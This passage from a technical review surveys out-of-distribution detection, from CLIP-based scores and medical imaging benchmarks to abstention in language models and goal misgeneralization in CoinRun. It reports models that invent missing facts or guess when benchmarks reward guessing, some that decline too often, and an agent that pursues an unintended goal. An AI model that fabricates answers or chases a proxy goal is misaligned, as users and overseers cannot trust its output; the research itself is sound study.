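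The softmax helps CLIP detect OOD pictures, even though it makes ordinary classifiers overconfident. CLIP gives an OOD picture nearly the same similarity to every caption, while a picture of a listed class has one caption that stands out. The softmax captures this difference because it compares each caption with the rest, whereas the highest similarity alone does not. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the list, Ming and colleagues found that the softmax cut the share of OOD pictures that the detector accepted from 69% to 43%.

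The length of the list matters as much as the method. On pictures from the same four OOD collections, the same CLIP model wrongly accepted 0.3% when the list had ten ImageNet classes, 33% when it had 100, and 43% when it had 1,000. It accepted under 0.1% when the list was the car models in Stanford-Cars. A developer with a short list of distinctive classes may not need a more elaborate method, at least if users' pictures are as unrelated to the list as these were.

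### Names for what does not belong

MCM compares a picture only with names the user wants. CLIP can compare it with any other words at little cost, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, used this to supply names for unwanted pictures too. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and measures how far each is from the listed names in CLIP's text space. It keeps the 10,000 most distant words as negative labels. The score is the share of the softmax that goes to the *K* listed names together, with *s̃*ⱼ as the similarity to the *j*-th of *M* negative labels:

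$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j/\tau}}$$

NegLabel uses a temperature of 0.01, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If the zebra photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to the negative label "savanna", that one word lowers its score to 0.01. A photograph of a cat with similarities of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.18 to "savanna" scores almost 1. Adding up the probabilities of the listed names also solves the problem of the two zebras, because the total doesn't depend on how the probability is split among those names. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a husky that CLIP confuses with a malamute. If both breeds are on the list, the confusion does not make the dog look OOD.

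With ImageNet's classes as the list, NegLabel accepted 25.4% of OOD pictures on average, compared with 43.9% for MCM. The share fell from 32.2% with MCM to 1.9% with NegLabel on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, but only from 58.5% to 43.6% on textures.

The choice of words made a large difference. With 10,000 random words instead of distant ones, NegLabel accepted 34.7% of OOD pictures. With 50,000 chosen words it accepted 31.7%, because a longer list has to include words closer to the wanted classes, and some of those fit ID pictures. But excluding the close words makes near-OOD pictures harder to reject, since those words would describe them. When the list had 100 ImageNet classes and the OOD pictures came from ten similar ones, NegLabel improved on MCM but still accepted 40% of the OOD pictures.

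Later work keeps the negative labels but changes how they are chosen. *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to propose them and applies them to object detection, where a system has to find and name each object in a scene. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual selection rules misjudge how words relate in meaning, and proposes a statistical correction. In all these methods, the negative labels are an explicit assumption about the outliers that a developer can read and edit, unlike the hidden assumptions of older scores.

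Defining in-distribution by a list of classes ignores every other property of the input, so a blurred or badly lit picture of a cat still counts as in-distribution, even if the model labels it "dog". A list also fits poorly when one picture contains several things. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) encounter this problem in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, which uses tissue scans that can include tumour, normal tissue and fat on the same slide. Their detector represents each diagnosis by combining the vector for its names with the vector for one example slide. One version divides a new slide into patches and scores it by the ten patches that best match each diagnosis. They report that the method outperformed 40 other detectors on more than 14,700 slides from five consortia. But the ten-patch version could still give a high score to a slide with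 a listed cancer in one corner and an unlisted one elsewhere, because it ignores the remaining patches.

### Which neighbouring fields went quiet

Miyai and colleagues examined what happened after CLIP to several research fields that had studied variants of the same problem. They counted papers using models like CLIP that appeared at leading venues up to June 2024. One paper appears in two rows.

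| Field | What it looks for | Papers | Status in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Inputs outside several listed classes | 13 | Growing |
| Sensory anomaly detection | Defects in a familiar kind of object | 6 | Growing |
| Semantic anomaly and novelty detection | New kinds of object, without naming the known ones | 2 | Inactive |
| Outlier detection | Odd items in a collection that is available as a whole | 1 | Inactive |
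| Open-set recognition | Unlisted classes, usually held out from the same dataset | 0 | Merged into OOD detection |

One-class semantic anomaly detection, in which all normal pictures show one kind of object, was the only field where research slowed because models had nearly solved its tests. Scores on its common datasets had reached about 99%. Developers had used outlier detection to clean large unlabelled collections, but it lost that purpose because CLIP needs far fewer pictures to learn a task. Open-set recognition had differed from OOD detection mainly in its test sets, which OOD researchers adopted.

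The count is more than two years old and covers only papers that used such models, so it does not measure the fields as a whole. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining ended research on detection.

Sensory anomaly detection also kept its old definition. A factory decides what a good part looks like, and a scratched part is anomalous no matter how many scratched parts the model's training data contained. The factory's standard can't always be put into words. Miyai and colleagues describe a metal nut whose only defect is that it lies upside down. A detector can recognize this defect only by comparing the nut with a picture of a correctly placed one.

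### The model's own errors

A developer who wants to prevent mistakes can define the unfamiliar as whatever the model gets wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Joris Guérin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection. If Ω(*x*) is the correct answer for an input *x*, the scope of a model *f* is the set of inputs that it answers correctly:

$$D_f = \{\, x : f(x) = \Omega(x) \,\}$$

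A perfect monitor accepts every input within a model's scope and rejects all others. Two models with the same training data have different scopes, so each needs its own monitor.

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference from OOD detection by brightening CIFAR-10 test pictures. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original pictures to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. One photograph of a cat is badly washed out at a factor of 4, yet the network still labels it "cat". The picture clearly differs from the training data, but rejecting it would only discard a correct answer.

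Suppose users send 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 at a brightness factor of 2. At the same accuracies, the network makes about 63 errors on the ordinary pictures and 196 on the brightened ones. A perfect OOD detector, which rejects every brightened picture and nothing else, would catch 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but would also discard 804 correct answers.

Unlisted classes are a better case for OOD detection, because any answer to them is wrong and rejecting them discards nothing useful. But when Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector on unlisted classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also misclassifies some ordinary pictures. That figure depends on how many OOD pictures the test contains. If a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on its listed classes sees 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 from unlisted classes, it makes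 1,063 errors, and the perfect detector catches 94% of them. If only ten pictures come from unlisted classes, the detector catches 10 of 73 errors, or 14%. Where OOD inputs are rare, most errors may be on familiar ones.

Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on 27 OOD datasets with two networks. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, although this advantage did not show in its results at separating ID from OOD images. Fitting it only to training images that the network had classified correctly raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%.

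An error-based definition is exact on a labelled test set, but in deployment the monitor must use the same confidence scores and distances as an OOD detector, so the definition mainly changes how researchers grade monitors. It also counts a lucky guess as a success, as when a network recognizes a boat only by the water around it. The set of inputs the monitor should flag changes whenever the developer retrains the model, so tests of the old monitor may not apply to the new one.

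Guérin and colleagues also mention a definition under which a set of pictures is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a minimum the user chooses. Pictures at a brightness factor of 2 are OOD if the minimum is 85% but not if it is 80%. This definition cannot determine whether a single picture is OOD, but it could help a developer decide which lighting conditions to allow.

### Stated operating conditions

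Engineers of automated vehicles specify in advance the conditions a system is designed for, which they call its operational design domain. This might restrict the system to motorways, in daylight and without snow. European aviation regulators use the same term in their guidance on machine learning. Medical device regulators similarly approve a product for an intended use, which can specify the type of scan and the patients. An input is then OOD if it falls outside the stated conditions, even if the model would have handled it correctly.

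Some conditions are easy to check without a learned detector. A car has a clock and a map, and a medical scanner normally records the type of scan in the image file, so a simple rule can reject the wrong type. Other conditions, such as smoke in a surgical video or an unexpected disease, appear only in the image.

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, measured how well detectors recognize medical changes of both kinds. They cite ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a technical specification that requires trustworthy systems to cope with unexpected inputs. Their benchmark uses 14 datasets to test 24 detection methods on three classifiers. One recognizes dividing cells in tissue slides, another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people in brain scans. The benchmark defines changes relative to each classifier's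 training data, but a hospital could include many of them in its stated conditions or exclude them.

The table gives the AUROC of MSP, ViM (which also uses the features), and a version of the Mahalanobis score that uses features from several layers of the network instead of only the last.

| Change from the training data | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from other scanners | 0.534 | 0.597 | 0.992 |
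| Slides of other cancers, mostly with other scanners or stains too | 0.559 | 0.627 | 0.918 |
| Surgical videos with smoke | 0.320 | 0.724 | 0.651 |
| Surgical videos with other instruments | 0.502 | 0.811 | 0.971 |
| Brain MRI of another type or from another scanner | 0.370 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Brain scans with strokes or tumours, or CT instead of MRI | 0.535 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

MSP was useless here, accepting 92% of the pictures it should have rejected on the near-OOD sets. When the instrument classifier was given videos of robotic surgery on pigs, it often labelled the unfamiliar tools "grasper", with an average confidence of 94%, compared with 79% for that label on familiar videos. Confidence-based methods had done better than feature-based methods on ImageNet but did worse on the medical images, so a ranking from ordinary photographs is a poor guide for a hospital.

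The multi-layer Mahalanobis score's excellent results should be interpreted with caution. The method sets its layer weights using examples of OOD data, which gives it an advantage. It also did much worse on one type of cancer whose slides came from the same laboratory and scanner as the training slides. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its success depends heavily on detecting changes in how the images look. If a hospital has approved several scanners, alarms triggered by a change of scanner are a nuisance, and the most important case to detect is an unexpected disease on the usual scanner.

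Whether a detector is wrong to flag images from a new scanner depends on the stated conditions. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test would count every such flag as a mistake. Gutbrod and colleagues instead reward a detector for flagging the change, because medical datasets are often too small to train a classifier that works on every scanner. Both choices are reasonable, but a developer who picks a detector using the wrong benchmark will get one that flags new scanners when it should accept them, or accepts them when it should flag them.

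In medicine, a list of diagnoses is not enough to define what is unfamiliar. For example, the benchmark's CT and MRI scans come from the same group of people, so the diagnoses are the same, but brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT. Gutbrod and colleagues counted CT as near-OOD because they expected the classifier to be unreliable on it. The next table applies the three definitions to an imaginary Alzheimer's detection product whose stated conditions allow only one type of MRI scan.

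| Input | Rejected by the class list? | Rejected as an error? | Rejected by the stated conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted MRI scan showing only a stroke | Yes | Yes | Only if they exclude stroke patients |
| Permitted MRI scan of an Alzheimer's patient, labelled "healthy" | No | Yes | No |
| CT scan of an Alzheimer's patient, labelled "healthy" | No | Yes | Yes |
| CT scan of an Alzheimer's patient, labelled correctly | No | No | Yes |

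In the last row, the stated conditions make the product reject a scan that it would have read correctly. A regulator may accept this drawback because nobody has tested the product on enough CT scans to know how often it would be right. The second row shows a more serious problem, because the conditions offer no protection against errors on permitted inputs. The conditions also depend on what the people who wrote them thought of. For example, a motorway with a mattress on it in clear daylight meets every condition about road, weather and time of day.

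A hospital can combine the three approaches by using a rule to check the type of scan, one detector to look for unlisted diseases, and another to estimate whether the classifier is wrong. But each detector adds false alarms. If each rejects 5% of the scans that the product would have read correctly, together they could send up to 10% of those scans back to a doctor.

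## Abstention and uncertainty estimates in language models

A general chatbot has no fixed list of diagnoses or approved type of scan, as a medical image classifier might, so the definition of "out-of-distribution" that carries over most easily is the one based on the model's own errors. Researchers studying this problem in language models now mostly estimate whether an answer is likely to be wrong. If the risk is too high, the system abstains, or declines to answer.

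### From unfamiliar inputs to poor outputs

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, linked abstention to the older problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fine-tuned a summarizer on BBC news articles, trained an English-to-French translation model, and tested both on texts from other sources. For some CNN articles, the summarizer wrote only "All images are copyrighted".

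The natural confidence score for such models is perplexity, the counterpart of MSP. For an output of *T* tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, written in response to an input *x*, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big)$$

Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens it writes. It did not help detect articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, because the summarizer's perplexity was, if anything, lower on them than on BBC articles.

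Ren and colleagues measured distance instead. They averaged the network's features over all the tokens of an output to get one vector *w*. They fitted one normal distribution to the vectors of human-written BBC summaries and another to those of the summarizer's outputs for general web pages. Their score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is the difference between the squared distances to the two:

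$$s_{\text{RMD}}(w) = d^2_{\text{BBC}}(w) - d^2_{\text{web}}(w)$$

A higher score means a less familiar text. Apart from constants, the score is the logarithm of the density ratio that follows from Bayes' rule, with web text used in place of the outliers. The table gives the AUROC with BBC articles as the in-distribution data.

| Score | CNN and *Daily Mail* | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
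|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The method failed on legal texts, one of the translation tests. Its AUROC there was 0.355, so it usually scored legal texts as more familiar than the ID sentences. The legal texts shared many words with the training data, and the model translated them well, so missing this shift did little harm.

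A detector that rejected every CNN article would also discard good summaries. Ren and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rate 400 summaries from four sources on a scale of 1 to 5, and checked how well each score predicted the ratings. The next table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a score ranks the summaries in the same order as the ratings and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

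| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance was nearly useless for telling good BBC summaries from bad ones. Its higher correlation on the mixture must come mostly from separating sources the model summarizes well from those it summarizes badly. Perplexity did better within BBC articles, but its correlation fell to 0.068 on chat dialogues. Because the two scores carry different information, their sum predicted quality on the mixture better than either alone. When the system withheld the summaries with the worst combined scores, it first withheld those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues. It kept nearly all the summaries of BBC, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles until it had withheld about 30% of the total.

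### Error rate and coverage

Ren and colleagues call this selective generation, after selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only some of its inputs. They trace the idea to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. If *s*(*x*) is a confidence score and τ a threshold, two quantities describe the system:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P\big(s(x) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P\big(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

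Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. A threshold on its confidence score withholds 40 answers, 25 of them wrong, which leaves 60 answers with 5 errors. Coverage falls to 60% and the error rate falls from 30% to about 8%, but the system also withholds 15 correct answers. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay near 30% however many answers the system withheld.

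An error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers. A system that answers only one easy question in a hundred may make no errors. Researchers therefore plot error rate against coverage or report the area under that curve. To do this, they need to know which answers are correct, but not which questions are OOD. The curve still depends on the mix of test questions, so a threshold that gives 8% errors on everyday questions may give a much higher error rate on less familiar topics.

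### Asking the model for its confidence

A developer can have the model estimate its own chance of being right instead of computing a score from the outside. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had the model answer a question, then showed it the answer in a second prompt and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability of "true" as the confidence score, which they call P(True).

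This score was meant to be calibrated, so that about 70% of answers scored 0.7 would be correct. Without examples in the prompt, calibration was poor and the scores clustered around 0.5. With 20 worked examples, calibration was reasonably good, and answers that scored above 0.5 were much more accurate than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, mainly when answers were short.

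One failure resembles the old problem with the softmax, which has no option for "none of these". When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last choice in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Including twenty examples in the prompt did not fix this.

They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The target for each training question was the fraction of 30 sampled answers that were correct. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the largest model usually answered correctly from the rest.

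| Test questions | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A trained confidence estimate has its own training distribution, so it is also subject to distribution shift. The version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on new tasks, which would make a system refuse too often. Underconfidence is usually the safer mistake, but it is not guaranteed, and the version with broader training was overconfident on the word problems.

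Training after pretraining can also distort a model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback gave probabilities that were far too extreme, though flattening them with a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that no temperature adjustment could fix.

### Semantic entropy

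A model that is guessing often gives different answers when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score that needs no labelled examples. Simple disagreement in wording is misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but not as answers. Their method therefore compares meanings:

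1. The system samples several answers to the same question, normally ten.
2. A language model checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The system computes the entropy of the groups, where *p*_c is the share of the probability that belongs to group *c*:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The standard version calculates these shares from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which works about as well, counts the answers in each group and so needs only the text. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is

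$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if no two did. If the ten answers were all worded differently, an entropy computed on the exact text would be 2.30 nats regardless of what they meant.

Entropy measures how spread out the samples are across groups, which is not quite the same as the chance of an error. Ten samples split evenly between two groups have an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 above, even though the leading answer has only half of the samples instead of 70%. A threshold of 0.75 would accept the even split and reject the clear majority.

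Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic, with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The AUROC, here the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, averaged 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy based on wording. A classifier trained on the model's features, similar to P(IK), reached 0.687. It did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, a mismatch that cannot arise with semantic entropy because it has no training set.

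The grouping can go wrong. In one case, it separated answers that gave the year a television service started from answers that gave the exact day. The method also takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Its main limitation is that it detects only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, the entropy is 0 and the system accepts the wrong answer.

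Unfamiliar inputs can also produce consistent errors. If a model decoded every shift cipher as if the shift were three, its ten answers to a message with a shift of two would agree and all be wrong. Semantic entropy would detect the failure only if the wrong answers varied. The AUROC figures include such consistent errors, so they show that varying errors were common in these tests, but not how common they are on inputs chosen to be unlike the training data.

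### Questions that have no answer

A model should abstain from answering some questions no matter how much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets and sorts them into six kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Why no definite answer is possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, or there is no agreed answer | How many people will be alive in the year 5000? |
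| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The facts may have changed since training | Who won last night's match? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Which city is the best to live in? |
| Underspecified context | The text leaves out a necessary fact | Anna buys some apples and eats two. How many are left? |
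| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | How long did the war last? |

An OOD detector would miss most of these. The question about apples uses ordinary words in an ordinary form, and similar questions are common on the web. An error-based approach is at least aimed at the relevant problem, predicting whether the model will answer incorrectly.

In their main comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, four Llama models, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo abstained when they should have. Abstention ranged from nearly always, on a set of known unknowns, to almost never, on medical cases with missing details. Size made hardly any difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

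Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such training most improves accuracy. When a problem was missing a fact, the models often made one up. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

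The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but do not act on it by abstaining. If so, the failure comes partly from what the models learned to do with their uncertainty. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many unnecessary refusals.

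Another language model judged which answers counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of answers from GPT-4o and a Llama model. Nobody checked it this way on reasoning models, whose answers may be harder to judge. The finding about reasoning also rests mainly on two open models from early 2025, and tests with different amounts of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The finding is a reason for caution about one way of training, but it doesn't measure how current systems behave.

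### Whether training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation that covers both the origin of false answers and their persistence. The origin lies in pretraining. They show that writing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose half of a set of statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model's probabilities serve to classify them. If the classifier is wrong on a share err_class of the set, the share of errors in the text that the model writes satisfies

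$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. An obscure person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and no pattern to learn, so valid dates are hard to tell from false ones and the model makes errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This extends the earlier evidence on rare tasks and concepts to single facts.

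Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance improves the expected score. They propose telling the model a confidence target *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If a model is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

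$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. With a target of 0.9, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces some of the incentive to guess to human raters, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and to the reward models trained on their choices. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not change that preference. AbstentionBench gives mixed support to the idea that models abstain less because training rewards guessing. In one openly documented series of models, abstention fell after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. But abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped during fine-tuning on example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues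 suspect that those examples included few such questions, so the earlier drop may reflect a gap in the data rather than a reward for guessing.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes to Xu and colleagues the more pessimistic view that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a calculator and a small database could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use, but it shows that the limit is as much about how many questions a system can answer as about whether its answers are true.

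Another gap in the proposal is that the penalty sets how high *p* must be for the model to answer, but the model still has to estimate *p*. This gap matters more for unfamiliar inputs, since Kadavath and colleagues' estimates were weakest on kinds of questions missing from the training data. Better incentives would make a model abstain when its estimate is low, but they would not prevent wrong answers caused by an estimate that is too high.

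### Measurements from 2026

Questions about invented things come closest to the old OOD test, because the training data should contain nothing about them. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that do not exist. The models made up answers to 33.4% of questions about what a concept meant, but to only 16.2% of questions about whether it existed, so the form of the question affects whether a model signals that a concept is unfamiliar. Gemma 3 fabricated answers 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their advantage came from general caution.

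*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the same trade-off with real subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of them correctly, but Llama declined more often, so it gave false descriptions of only 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all the questions. Refusal rates this high are hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmarks push all developers toward guessing.

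The newest independent figures come from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of specialist factual questions, scored 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. The index runs from −100 to 100. The table shows two models that had the highest accuracy at different times in 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming every response is correct, wrong or a refusal.

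| Model | Index | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

On the questions they did not answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time and Fable 5.1 about 69%. Fable 5.1, the later model, answered more questions correctly and guessed less often on the rest, but it still guessed more often than it declined. The most accurate model is not necessarily the most reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon led the latest Artificial Analysis ranking with an index of 54, compared with 33 for the leader earlier in the year. Since no model exceeded 68% accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon can have answered at most about 14% of the questions incorrectly.

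A model can achieve a low rate of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly by declining nearly everything, regardless of what it knows. In one edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Because these questions have definite answers, even a high index is weak evidence of how a model handles false premises or missing facts.

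### The loss of a separate warning

Abstention, like OOD detection, refuses to answer when a score crosses a threshold. It doesn't need a reference distribution, and it can also catch mistakes on familiar subjects.

The drawback is that the warning now depends on the model's own judgement. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, and semantic entropy is high only when the model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Both can miss an error when the model gets the answer wrong. Similarly, the surgical classifier's confidence stayed high on unfamiliar tools, even though distances in its features revealed them.

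Distance is not fully independent either, since it uses features that the same network learned. But the developer chooses the reference data, so the comparison adds some information missing from the model's confidence. Ren and colleagues' combined score worked for this reason, and a company that adapts a model to one purpose can still use it. A bank can measure how far a message lies from those of its past customers, and withhold an answer if either the distance or the model's uncertainty is high. The developer of a general chatbot has no comparable set of past messages that defines what the system is for, so it must rely much more on the model's uncertainty.

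## Shifts that web data do not cover

Distance and uncertainty scores are used to find inputs that a model will probably handle badly. Safety researchers also worry about a system that acts skilfully in an unfamiliar situation but does the wrong thing. Web pretraining makes most text and pictures familiar to a system, but developers shape and check its behaviour later, in a much narrower range of situations that includes tasks with rewards, answers that people have rated, and safety tests. These researchers are concerned about the shift from those situations to the ones in which the system eventually acts.

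### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to increase reward. They put the coin at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level, and then placed it at random in the test levels. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities under the shift but pursues an unintended goal.

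Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and counted successes on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. That sounds respectable, but the coin often lies on the way. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

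Armstrong and colleagues define the failure with two reward functions. *R* rewards getting the coin and *R*′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. If π is the agent's behaviour, and π with a superscript is the best behaviour for that reward, then

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R} \approx \pi^{R'} \ \text{in training}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{in the test}$$

In training, the same moves achieve both goals, so the rewards don't show which one the designers intended. The obstacles did vary between levels, and the agent could earn rewards reliably only by learning to handle obstacles in general. That is why, outside training, the agent still handled obstacles well but pursued the wrong goal. Another million levels of the same kind would not have resolved the ambiguity, but Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the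 problem.

It can be hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". In a maze game, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of cases. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, which the training did not specify.

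### Whether a detector would have helped

If a detector had flagged the misplaced coin, the agent could have received help in time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. The helper was a second agent trained on levels with moved coins, and it chose the next move whenever a score crossed a threshold.

Five of the scores used the first agent's output for its next action. One of these was its highest probability, which is the MSP baseline. With these scores, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, first on the raw image and then on the agent's internal features. Every method beat playing without help, but none beat asking at random moments, which did clearly better than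 the five action scores and about as well as the anomaly detector. Random requests probably did well because they brought in the helper early in the level.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to learn when asking for help is useful. The policy that received the image asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy that received only the agent's features asked less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin, because in training the agent could succeed without looking for one. Li and colleagues' classifier had failed on dogs for a similar reason, because its task never required telling them from cats.

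A network pretrained on the web would probably represent coins, so pretraining might fix this part of the problem. The detector would still have to treat a moved coin as important and thousands of new arrangements of platforms and monsters as unimportant, but the training levels provide no basis for that distinction. An alarm also would not provide the knowledge of what to aim for, which the helper supplied in this experiment.

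### Narrow references in later training

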